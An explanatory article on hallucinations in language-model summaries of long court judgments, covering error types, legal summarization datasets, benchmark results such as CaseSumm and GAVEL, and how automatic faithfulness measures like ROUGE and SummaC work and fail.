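# Hallucination in abstractive summaries of long legal judgments

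## Legal judgments, their summaries and what counts as unsupported

A court judgment is the document in which a court decides a dispute and gives its reasons. In common-law countries such as India, Britain and the United States, earlier decisions guide or bind later courts, so lawyers must read many judgments to find the few they can cite. Courts and legal publishers employ experts to summarize judgments for lawyers, and researchers have been trying to get language models to write these summaries.

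An abstractive summary restates the judgment in new sentences. When a model generates the summary, it sometimes contains a claim the judgment does not support, such as a wrong sum, an invented statute, or a party's argument reported as the court's holding. Researchers call such a claim a hallucination.

People who read only the summary are most at risk. A lawyer may cite the case for a rule the court never laid down, and a litigant without a lawyer may drop a good claim or pursue a hopeless one. Neither is likely to notice the error, because the false sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean judicial work, includes a case in which the Korean Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The court rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. A candidate summary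 described the Supreme Court as agreeing with the appeal court, and it reduced capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold. The language model A.X 3.1 Light was given the summary to assess and accepted it.

### What a judgment contains

Most judgments contain the same elements, though courts do not always label them with headings. The UK Supreme Court's short press summary of *D.E.L.T.A. Merseyside v Uber Britannia* (2025) includes most of them.

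The *facts* concern private hire vehicles, which passengers book in advance through an operator such as Uber. The *procedural history* is the path of the case through the lower courts. Uber had asked the High Court to declare that a 1976 Act, which governs the trade outside London and Plymouth, obliges every operator to contract with the passenger as principal (in its own name, not as the driver's agent). The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not. The *arguments of the parties* include Uber's submission that "accepting a booking" implies accepting a contractual duty to fulfil it. The *reasoning* is the court's answer to the arguments. Under the section at the centre of the case, the law treats the operator as liable once a contract of hire exists, but the section does not prescribe how operators must contract. The *holding* is the decision on the point of law, here that the Act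 imposes no such obligation. The *disposition* is the practical outcome, here the dismissal of Uber's appeal.

The *ratio decidendi* is the principle on which the decision rests, and *obiter dicta* are a judge's remarks on other matters. Judges who sit together may also write *separate opinions*. A judge who agrees with the result but wants to add reasons writes a concurrence, and one who disagrees writes a dissent. The Conversation's *How to read a Supreme Court case* points out that neither kind binds other courts in the United States, though both help readers guess how the justices will treat later cases.

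Judgments are hard to summarize because one document can contain several incompatible statements of the law. In the Uber case, the High Court, Uber itself and another court interpreting the separate London rules all took the opposite view to the holding. A model that copies one of those views word for word, without attributing it, reports the opposite of what the court decided.

For *Legal Case Document Summarization* (Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), two law graduates labelled each of 9,380 sentences from 50 Indian Supreme Court judgments by its role in the judgment: facts, argument, statute, precedent, ratio or "ruling by present court". The last label specifies the *present* court because judgments also recount what other courts ruled. The legal experts the researchers consulted wanted a good summary to represent all of these segments.

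### Summaries written by experts

A *headnote* is a summary printed at the top of a published case report. According to ICLR's *What is a Law Report?*, a guide from the publisher of the official Law Reports in England, most modern headnotes have two parts. The first outlines the facts and issues, and the second, after the word "Held", sets out the proposition of law. A qualified lawyer writes the report. Drafting the proposition takes care, because it can mislead readers about how widely the rule applies if it is too general, or miss the principle if it is too narrow.

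Headnotes differ in how much they are meant to cover. Magrath, in *The art craft of the headnote*, insists that a headnote is not a précis of the judgment, and that the worst fault of a poor one is usually redundant matter. *The Anatomy of a Law Report*, from Scottish Law Reports, describes a much fuller headnote, with the applicable law, the earlier decision under appeal, the main arguments on each side and even the judges' obiter remarks. So what a model learns to include in a summary depends on which publisher's headnotes it is trained on.

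The US Supreme Court's equivalent is the *syllabus*, which the court's Reporter of Decisions prepares. Each syllabus carries a notice that it is not part of the court's opinion, citing *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* describes how counsel in that case relied on the Reporter's summary of an earlier decision, *Hawley v. Diller*, and the summary was more favourable to their side than the decision itself. The court replied that the headnote was "a misinterpretation of the scope of the decision". Counsel represented the federal government, according to *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2013). Human summaries can therefore be wrong too, and they have misled well-resourced lawyers.

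A *press summary* is the UK Supreme Court's own account of a judgment, written for the public under the headings of background, judgment and reasons. It gives paragraph numbers so that readers can check each point, and ends with a note that the full judgment is the only authoritative document.

Researchers use these texts as *reference summaries*, training models on them and scoring the models' output against them. The texts are practical but imperfect references. The legal experts who advised Shukla and colleagues were not very satisfied with the Indian headnotes, and expert summaries sometimes contain statements that are not in the judgment.

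### Summaries written by models

An *extractive* summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an *abstractive* summary consists of new sentences. Copying helps prevent invention, but a copied sentence can mislead when it is taken out of context. It may say "he" without the name that "he" referred to, or appear without the next sentence, which qualified it. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2024) notes earlier work that found several kinds of misleading statement in extractive summaries for reasons like these. Still, when Shukla and colleagues had law practitioners assess the output of models from around 2020, the practitioners often preferred the extractive summaries.

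New sentences can be shorter and clearer because the writer can merge points that lie forty pages apart, but they can also introduce errors. A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each one from the tokens that are probable given everything before it. This procedure does not check the finished sentence against the judgment.

A model's *context window* is the most text it can process at once, measured in tokens. BART, which many of the legal studies use, takes 1,024 tokens, or a few pages. Longformer models, built for long documents, take 16,384. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which Deroy and colleagues tested in 2024, takes 128,000. When a judgment is too long, the simplest remedies are to cut off the end or to use *chunking*. Shukla and colleagues divide the judgment into consecutive pieces without breaking sentences, give each piece an equal share of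 the target length, have the model summarize each piece separately, and join the summaries in order.

Most systems are *end-to-end*, meaning that one model produces the summary from the source in a single step. Santosh, Farag and Grabmair (2025), in *CoPERLex*, object that this leaves several tasks implicit, such as finding the important content, ordering it and staying true to the source. They argue that it also makes it hard to correct one kind of error without making something else worse. They propose separate components for selection, planning and writing.

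### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the two usual classes of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* hallucination is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the Uber case, a summary stating that the Supreme Court allowed the appeal would contain an intrinsic hallucination. If the judgment does not give the number of Uber drivers on Merseyside, a summary that gave one would contain an extrinsic hallucination, even if the number was right.

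Papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies the distinction to summaries of BBC news articles. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if the model misuses terms that are in the source, and extrinsic if the model adds material from outside it. One of its intrinsic examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", on the ground that the article does not confirm this. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, a claim that the article merely fails to confirm would be extrinsic. Two teams could therefore agree on every error in a set of summaries and still report different proportions of each type.

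Legal scholars use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in a third way. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) counts any departure from the text in the prompt as intrinsic, or "closed-domain", and gives mischaracterizing an opinion as its legal example. It keeps "extrinsic", or "open-domain", for departures from the training data or from the facts of the world. The distinction matters for reading the paper's best-known result, that four models of the time hallucinated on between 58% and 88% of direct questions about US federal cases. The models were answering from memory, so those percentages are not error rates for summaries, where the model is given the judgment.

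A separate distinction is between *faithful*, meaning supported by the source, and *factual*, meaning true in the world. Suppose a 2015 judgment applies a two-year time limit for bringing a claim, and the legislature extends the limit to three years in 2018. A model that has picked up the amendment from its training data writes that the claimant had "two years (now three)" to sue. The addition is factual but not faithful, because the judgment doesn't mention the change. A summary can also be faithful but not factual, for example if the judge gives the wrong year for an earlier case and the summary repeats the error.

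Maynez and colleagues observed that researchers had no consensus on whether a true addition to a summary should count as an error. They thought it should not, provided that it makes the summary better. People routinely draw on background knowledge when they summarize. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were false. The study used small models that wrote one-sentence news summaries, so the figure is a poor guide to current models, but it shows why readers cannot assume that additions are true. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers treat additions with caution because they are hard to verify.

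Dahl and colleagues argue from legal practice that lawyers can sometimes accept a departure from the prompt but not a misstatement of the law. In summaries of judgments, the two overlap more than this suggests. A precedent is law because a court decided it, so a summary that misreports the holding also misstates the law. The two differ mainly over additions like the amendment above, which depart from the judgment without misstating the law. For these, the strict rule seems better because an annotator can apply it using only the judgment. The reader loses little, since an editor can still mention the amendment in a labelled note.

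Recent work tends to use the strict rule. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) instructs its models to label a summary as hallucinated if it contains a contradiction or an unsupported factual claim. The models must judge by meaning rather than exact wording, and an omission alone does not count. Maynez and colleagues likewise exempted paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source.

Both exemptions are harder to apply to law than to news. A lawyer who reads "The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal" knows that the Court of Appeal's decision stands, but an annotator without legal training might mark that inference as unsupported. Omission can also cause hallucination. If a summary omits "outside London" from the statement that British law lets operators take bookings as the drivers' agents, the statement also covers London, which the Uber judgment does not support.

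### The main datasets

The evidence on summaries of judgments comes largely from a few collections that pair judgments with expert summaries. Shukla and colleagues built IN-Abs from 7,130 Indian Supreme Court judgments with their headnotes, and UK-Abs from 793 UK Supreme Court judgments with their press summaries. *Findings of the JUST-NLP 2025 Shared Task on Summarization* (Datta, Paul and colleagues, 2025) introduced InLSum, which has 1,800 judgments from prominent Indian courts, for a competition.

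| Dataset | One source is | Average source | Average reference summary | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-Abs (test set) | an Indian Supreme Court judgment | 4,783 words | 932 words | Deroy and colleagues |
| UK-Abs (test set) | a UK Supreme Court judgment | 14,476 words | 1,095 words | Deroy and colleagues |
| InLSum (test set) | an Indian court judgment | 7,920 words | 621 words | Datta and colleagues |
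| CanLII | a Canadian court decision | 4,914 tokens | 291 tokens | Santosh and colleagues |
| SuperSCOTUS | a US Supreme Court case | 5,406 tokens | 902 tokens | Santosh and colleagues |
| Multi-LexSum, long summaries | a US civil rights case file | 103,712 tokens | 726 tokens | Santosh and colleagues |
| Multi-LexSum, short summaries | a US civil rights case file | 137,042 tokens | 143 tokens | Santosh and colleagues |

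The table gives lengths in tokens. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the sources for its long summaries average 75,543 words, which implies roughly 1.4 tokens per word when compared with the table's figure. At that rate, a typical CanLII decision has about 3,600 words, and a typical UK-Abs judgment is about four times as long.

Unlike the other collections, Multi-LexSum draws on whole case files from large US civil rights lawsuits. These files include complaints and settlement agreements as well as judges' opinions and orders, with an average of about nine documents per case for the long summaries. The summaries come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, where law students and lawyers read the docket (the chronological list of filings), pick out the documents that record major events, and write from a checklist of facts. A more experienced colleague then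 reviews each draft. A typical summary takes one to four hours. It recounts the history of a lawsuit, which may have been settled without any court ruling on who was right.

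## What models get wrong in summaries of judgments, and how often

The first detailed catalogue of these errors used Indian cases. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023), in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement*, had several models summarize the 100 test judgments in IN-Abs, then compared suspicious sentences with the judgments. Two were general-purpose OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The others were Legal-Pegasus and Legal-LED, much smaller models *fine-tuned* (trained further) on American securities litigation, and versions of both trained further on 7,030 Indian judgments and their headnotes. The same researchers tested newer models, including GPT-4 Turbo, in a 2024 follow-up. All of these models are now old, so their mistakes show what kinds of error a summary can contain but not how often a current model makes them.

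### Wrong names, numbers and citations

Many of the errors are wrong details. In the 2024 follow-up, summaries changed a sum of Rs 29,500 to Rs 27,000 and described a Moroccan claimant as Tunisian. One summary cited Section 387 of the Indian Penal Code, a citation with no basis in the judgment. The section exists and concerns extortion by threats of death or serious injury, so a reader who checked only the statute book would not catch the mistake.

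In the 2023 study, Legal-LED dated an event in a 1961 case to 2019. It called a judge, V. Ramaswami, "M.K. Ramaswami", apparently mixing his name with that of M.K. Ramamurthi, a lawyer in the same case. It also put American courts and statutes into Indian cases. Text-davinci-003 described Deoria, a place, as a language.

Models also garble citations to precedents. *CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of US Supreme Court opinions, some of them by a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. One opinion cites *Sherbert v. Verner*, 374 U.S. 398, which became "Sherbert v. Velelline, 416 U.S. 456" in Mistral's summary. A lawyer who searched for that name would find no such case, so the error is at least easy to catch.

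Other errors are mechanical. GPT-3.5 Turbo began a sentence about an application "under sections 4 and 5 of the", broke off before naming the Contempt of Courts Act, 1952, and continued with words from a different sentence. Deroy and colleagues had split the judgments into chunks of at most 1,024 words and capped the length of each chunk's summary, and most errors of this type occurred at the joins. Readers can see that something is missing but can't always tell what. In another case, the summary lost the court's explanation of how it interpreted the word "succession", which was central to the dispute.

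### Confused roles, events and reasoning

In the more serious errors, the summary gives a correct name the wrong role. One Indian judgment lists four lawyers, followed by the words "for the appellants". GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the lawyers as the appellants, so its summary said they had been convicted of contempt of court. A program that only looks for names missing from the judgment would not catch this error, because all four names appear there. Legal-Pegasus made a similar mistake when it named one firm as both the seller and the buyer of the same castor oil.

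The fine-tuned Mistral model misreported facts. *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) concerned a prisoner on death row in Texas. According to Mistral's summary, the District Court ruled for him and held the state's death penalty scheme unconstitutional, but the court rejected every ground he raised. In *Haynes v. Washington* (1963), a suspect testified that the police kept him from contacting anyone until five to seven days after his arrest. In Mistral's summary, the five to seven days ran from when he signed his statement. The difference matters because isolation can help to show that the police coerced a confession, but it cannot have caused one that was already signed. Mistral also described the petitioner in *DeFunis v. Odegaard* (1974) as black. The opinion strongly implies that he was white, and his complaint was about a law school's preference for minority applicants.

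GPT-4 Turbo's errors in the same study were harder to spot. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a man displayed an altered American flag. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the Supreme Court rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol. The court actually assumed, for the sake of argument, that the interest was valid, and still held the statute unconstitutional as applied to him. The summary gives the right result but the wrong reason, and a lawyer who relied on it would cite the case for a point the court chose not to decide.

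Legal-Pegasus failed to distinguish a rule from its exception. In contracts where the seller delivers goods "free on board" a ship, the buyer ordinarily has to get the export licence, but the Indian judgment mentioned one special case in which the sellers had to. The summary reported both as holdings of the Court of Appeal, so the two statements contradict each other even though each has some basis in the source. The Indian-trained version of Legal-LED produced a sentence that began "The Court was right in holding that the Court was wrong in holding". The case was an appeal from the Bombay High Court to the Supreme Court, and the sentence doesn't make clear which court is which.

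In none of the sixteen examples in the 2023 study or the six in *CaseSumm* does a summary present counsel's argument or a dissent as the holding. The *CaseSumm* examples include no dissents because Heddaya and colleagues removed concurring and dissenting opinions from the text before giving it to the models. The closest documented example of such an error is the Korean mortgage case, in which a summary said the Supreme Court agreed with the court it overruled.

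*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, sorts errors in summaries of financial texts into ten types, and most of them fit the legal examples. Calling the lawyers appellants is an entity swap, the suspect's isolation is a temporal confusion, and the two licence rules are merged claims. The list also includes dropped qualifiers and over-generalization, but it has no type for a change in a statement's legal status. In the flag case, GPT-4 Turbo named the right court and issue but reported the court's assumption as a rejection. A list of error types for judgments would need to separate what a court assumed, what it recounted and what it decided.

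### Why the early catalogue gives no error rate

Deroy and colleagues saw common errors "in most summaries generated by almost all abstractive models and LLMs", but this is not an error rate. They chose sentences to read because an automatic check had given them a low score for support, or because they contained a number or name that a program could not find in the judgment. Counting errors in such a sample would overstate how often they occur in the summaries as a whole. The errors they described as common were ones such as broken sentences at the joins between chunks, which depend on the procedure as much as on the model.

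For all 100 judgments, the study used a program to calculate what share of the numbers and names in each summary also appeared in the source. The shares were 96% for numbers and 92% for names when GPT-3.5 Turbo had a target length in its prompt, and 82% and 72% for Legal-LED without Indian training. The program has trouble recognizing names in Indian legal documents, which distorts the figures for names. It also counts a name as correct if it appears anywhere in the source, so it would miss the error about the lawyers convicted of contempt. The figures are a rough guide to how many numbers and names the models made up, but they don't measure confused roles or misreported reasoning.

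### What law students found in Supreme Court summaries

To estimate how often errors occur, people with legal training need to read summaries that were not selected for suspected errors. In their 2024 follow-up, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh had law students evaluate summaries from the best-performing models. Heddaya and colleagues had law students compare summaries by models and human writers and count false statements.

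*CaseSumm* pairs about 25,600 Supreme Court opinions, from 1815 to 2019, with their official syllabuses. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 5,455 of the pairs. They did not fine-tune GPT-4 Turbo, but used ten pairs to choose its prompt. Second- and third-year law students then read an opinion and five summaries of it without knowing who or what had written each one. The summaries were the official syllabus, one from each model, one from Westlaw (a commercial database), and one from Oyez (a free website about the court).

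The students ranked the five summaries on whether they included everything relevant, left out anything irrelevant and were clear. Heddaya and colleagues also asked whether the style suggested an experienced attorney. The students then reported how many facts in each summary were false, based on their own reading of the opinion.

The students most often preferred GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, especially for clarity. On the four rankings, the official syllabuses did no better than the models. The students found ten errors in fine-tuned Mistral's summaries, and about 20% of those summaries had at least one. But GPT-4 Turbo was about as accurate as the syllabuses and Oyez.

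The students made only 57 readings, covering 33 cases. If the readings are independent, ten flawed summaries out of 57 are consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 29%. The students may also have missed errors, especially subtle ones like the flag example, which would make the models look better than they are. Mistral also had more opportunities to make errors because its summaries were longer, averaging 447 words across the full test set compared with 321 for GPT-4 Turbo.

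Some of the errors are also debatable. GPT-4 Turbo described the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a regulatory body that oversees the audits of public companies. The researchers list this as a hallucination because, according to the opinion, the board has much wider powers over accounting firms, including over their hiring and professional development. But the board does oversee those audits, so the description is only incomplete, and under the strict definition in recent work, an omission alone is not a hallucination.

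Even so, the study shows that choosing a model by automatic scores is risky. On ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with the syllabus, fine-tuned Mistral scored 23.0 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 19.2. Someone who relied on that score would have picked Mistral, which made the most errors. Training on syllabuses taught Mistral to write in their style, but the students' error counts suggest that it did little to make its summaries accurate.

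### Twelve models on whole case files

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested more recent models on much longer sources. As in Multi-LexSum, each source is a whole case file from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The test used 20 cases each at about 32,000, 64,000, 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Of the 100 cases, 83 were filed in 2025, which reduces the chance that the models had seen them in training.

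The numbers below describe only these twelve models, all from 2025. Dou and colleagues mention GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 as stronger systems, but their results do not cover either.

The main test is a checklist of 26 items that a summary should include where they apply, such as the filing date, the judge's name, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. For each item, a language model extracts the details from the summary under test and from an expert's summary, then compares them. *Precision* is the share of details in the tested summary that match the expert's. *Recall* is the share of the expert's details that the tested summary includes. If the expert mentions six rulings and the tested summary mentions four, of which three match, precision is 75% and recall is 50%. The *F1* score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 60% here. For an item with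 only one detail, such as the filing date, a partial match gets half credit.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall at 32K tokens | Recall at 512K tokens | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 41.9 | 695 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 586 |
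| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 943 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 712 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 61.5 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 58.9 | 37.2 | 391 |
| Qwen3 32B | 63.0 | 46.7 | 51.8 | 55.9 | 34.1 | 371 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.1 | 43.4 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 32.1 | 324 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 69.3 | 40.4 | 49.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 293 |
| Gemma3 12B | 65.9 | 38.0 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 25.7 | 264 |
| Gemma3 27B | 64.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 | 270 |

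The expert summaries averaged 885 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1, at 59.1. It did very well on items with a single answer, scoring 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name. The five best models all did worse on rulings and facts, which required collecting several details from different documents, and worst on related cases, settlements and court monitoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0 and 0.12 on its three weakest settlement items, but only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so those scores are weak evidence.

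The checklist does not capture everything. Some 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside it, averaging 6.8 each. Dou and colleagues scored these separately, along with similarity of writing style, and combined the results:

overall score = 0.9 × [(1 − *r*) × checklist + *r* × other facts] + 0.1 × style

Here *r* is the proportion of the expert summary that falls outside the checklist, 11% on average. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched the most facts outside the checklist but scored only about 17 out of 100. GPT-5 had the lowest style score because it often wrote in list-like sections when the prompt asked for a narrative. Gemini 2.5 Pro again came first overall, with 55.4 in the results table. The paper's text gives 51.0, which does not fit the formula.

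The scores also include the marking model's mistakes. When people extracted checklist details from the same summaries, their results agreed with one another at an F1 of 83.6. GPT-5's extractions agreed with theirs at 72.2, and GPT-oss 20B's at 69.2. A summary that stated all the expert's facts in different words would therefore probably score well below 100.

### Whether models omit more than they invent

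Dou and colleagues conclude that current models are more likely to leave out key information than to hallucinate. Their main evidence is that ten of the twelve models had higher precision than recall, by roughly ten points or more. But precision here is measured against the expert's summary, so a true detail that the expert left out lowers a model's score just as an invented one does.

One case in the paper shows how easily this can happen. A Palestinian woman in immigration detention in Texas asked a federal court to release her. The expert's summary mentions a magistrate judge without naming her and covers the case only up to July 1, 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both name the magistrate judge, Rebecca Rutherford, and report an action the district judge took on July 16. The checklist asks for judges' names and court rulings, but these details have nothing to match in the expert's summary,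 even though both models took them from the same file.

GPT-5's scores also suggest this. On the shortest files it wrote 960 words on average, about twice as many as the experts, and its precision was 46.8. On the longest files it wrote 840 words to the experts' 1,339, and its precision rose to 63.1. Precision probably rose because the longer expert summaries contained matches for more of GPT-5's true details, since it would be odd for the model to invent less when it had sixteen times as much to read. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a weaker model that wrote under 300 words, had the highest precision in the table.

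The 33% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's details that found no match include true details the expert skipped, partial matches and marking errors, so the hallucination rate is probably much lower than 33%. This strengthens the conclusion that models omit more than they invent, because precision overstates how much they invent. *GAVEL* does not measure how many details were invented, which would require checking the unmatched ones against the case files.

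The size of the gap is uncertain too. Dou and colleagues also counted how often Gemini 2.5 Pro included too little or too much for each checklist item, compared with the expert. The text of the paper gives median rates of 76.5% for too little and 26.5% for too much, but a caption gives 70% and 59%. Omission is more common in both sets of figures, by 50 percentage points in the text and 11 in the caption.

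The higher count of omissions does not make them more dangerous than false statements. A reader may look for settlement terms that are missing from a summary, but has no reason to check the judgment when the summary supplies false ones.

### Longer files and shorter summaries

Recall fell for every model between the shortest and the longest files. For most models, this was partly because the longer files did not fit. The researchers cut text from the end of each document until the file fit, so the model did not receive some of what the expert described. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 accept a million tokens, enough for every file, but their overall scores still dropped by 4 to 11 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's checklist F1 fell by about 10%. GPT-5 was the exception, with its F1 rising from 52.6 on the shortest files to 55.4 on the longest.

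The models' summaries also grew little as the case files got longer. The experts wrote 470 words on average for the shortest cases and 1,339 for the longest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 405 to 560. At that length, it was bound to miss much of what the experts included. Dou and colleagues doubt that length explains much, because longer summaries from the proprietary models did not score higher (the correlation was −0.11). But that calculation combines easy and hard cases, and most models wrote more for the hard ones, which could hide a benefit from length.

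Each length also has its own set of cases, and longer files usually come from more complicated lawsuits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of a harder case. The losses were in recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision rose slightly, from 63.4 on the shortest files to 68.1 on the longest, so *GAVEL* offers no sign that the model hallucinated more on longer files.

### Reading a file piece by piece

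The information missing from the summaries was often in the case files. Dou and colleagues also had models fill in the checklist directly from those files, split into chunks of 16,000 tokens. For each checklist item, the model read the chunks in order and updated its answer as it went. Recall was 28.2 points higher on average than in the summaries by the five best proprietary models. The gain was 45.9 points for related cases and 36.6 for settlements, but only 13.9 for basic facts such as the filing date, which the summaries already handled well. The comparison somewhat favors the checklist method, since a checklist, unlike a summary, can be as long as it needs to be.

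Despite the extra recall, the best chunk-by-chunk run, with Qwen3 30B-A3B, had an F1 of only 38.8, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1 when it read the whole file at once for each item. In the chunked runs, a wrong answer from an early chunk tended to stay on the list, and the models often filled in items that the expert had left blank. Some of those extra answers may be correct, since they were again scored against the expert's summary and not the file.

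A third method gave Qwen3 30B-A3B tools to search the file and choose which passages to read, with a separate run for each of the 26 items. It scored 43.5 and used 59% fewer tokens than the same model reading every chunk. GPT-5 scored 72.2 when it extracted the checklist from the expert's finished summary, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the right details in a long file and deciding which ones belong in the summary.

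## How automatic faithfulness measures work and where they fail

Checking summaries by hand is slow. The law students in *CaseSumm* completed 57 readings, whereas Deroy and colleagues tested 19 ways of generating a summary on 200 judgments in their 2024 follow-up, or 3,800 summaries. At that scale, researchers rely on programs. Some programs compare the summary with an expert's reference summary, but only those that compare it with the judgment can measure faithfulness.

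One error from the follow-up makes a good test for each measure. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 summarized a UK Supreme Court case between a woman and the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), and described "the agency's attempt to recover £4.5m from her". That sum is not in the judgment, which does mention "US $2.5m" and clause 4.5 of a settlement deed. Deroy and colleagues suspect that the model confused the two.

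### Word overlap with an expert's summary

ROUGE measures the word overlap between a summary and a reference summary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) calls it the most popular measure of this kind. ROUGE-2 calculates precision, recall and F1 from the pairs of neighbouring words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

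Suppose the sum at stake was US $2.5m and the expert wrote "The agency tried to recover US $2.5m from her". The false sentence "The agency tried to recover £4.5m from her" has seven pairs of adjacent words, and five of them are among the eight in the expert's sentence, so its ROUGE-2 F1 score is 67%. The true sentence "SOCA wanted $2.5m back from the appellant" scores zero because it shares no pairs with the expert's.

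The false sum lowers the ROUGE score even less in a full summary, because a summary of 1,000 words has 999 word pairs and one wrong word affects two of them. Including a true statement that the expert left out doesn't raise the score, but repeating an unsupported statement from the expert's summary does.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) described the automatic measures then in use as largely insensitive to factual errors. This fits the *CaseSumm* results, in which the model with the higher ROUGE-2 score made more errors. ROUGE can still help show whether a summary covers the same points as the expert's summary.

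### Matching names and numbers

The simplest comparison with the judgment looks for names and numbers that are not in it. The two measures are NEPrec, for names ("named entities"), and NumPrec, for numbers:

NEPrec = names in the summary that also occur in the source ÷ all names in the summary

NumPrec = numbers in the summary that also occur in the source ÷ all numbers in the summary

If a summary contains 20 numbers and 19 of them occur somewhere in the judgment, NumPrec is 0.95.

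Whether NumPrec catches the £4.5m depends on how the program extracts numbers. If it compares the whole expression "£4.5m", it finds no match and marks an error. If it keeps only the digits, it finds "4.5" in "clause 4.5" and counts the amount as correct. But comparing whole expressions can also mark correct amounts as errors, because "$2,500,000" would not match "US $2.5m".

Long judgments are full of paragraph numbers, section numbers and dates, which makes accidental matches more likely. A sum can also match in the wrong role, as the lawyers' names did in the contempt case. For example, a summary might give the sum one party claimed as the sum the court awarded.

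*Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a study of Indian judgments, still uses NEPrec but warns that the metric's accuracy depends on how well a program recognizes names. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tested a similar name check on news summaries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected, was 56.8%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

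### Entailment between pairs of sentences

Entailment-based measures compare whole statements. A model receives two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. These models learned mostly from pairs of single sentences, and they do poorly on long documents. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a model given a whole article and a three-sentence summary estimated a 0.91 probability of entailment, although the article did not support the third sentence.

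Their measure, SummaC, therefore splits both texts into sentences and tests every pair. For the same example, the entailment probabilities were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
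| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages them:

SummaC-ZS = (1/*N*) × Σ*ⱼ* max*ᵢ* *E*(*i*, *j*)

Here *N* is the number of summary sentences, and *E*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*. The score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67, and the low values in the third column show which sentence is unsupported.

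A single outlying probability can distort the highest value, so the other version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the probabilities in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns those counts into a score for the sentence. On six collections of news summaries, SummaC-Conv had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS.

To catch the incorrect £4.5m figure, SummaC would need a judgment sentence that states the sum the agency sought, and an entailment model that gives a low score when the amount and currency differ but nearly everything else matches. It would also need to give the correct version of the summary sentence a high score, because otherwise a low score would not show that the sum was wrong. That is hard here because the summary sentence also reports that the Supreme Court allowed the woman's appeal, and a judgment is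 unlikely to state the outcome and the sum in one sentence. SummaC might therefore give the summary sentence a low score even if the amount were correct.

Laban and colleagues recognized this problem with summary sentences that merge several source sentences. On news, taking the source two sentences at a time raised SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%. But the articles in one of their collections averaged just 33 sentences, and the sentences that a summary merges from a judgment may be hundreds of sentences apart.

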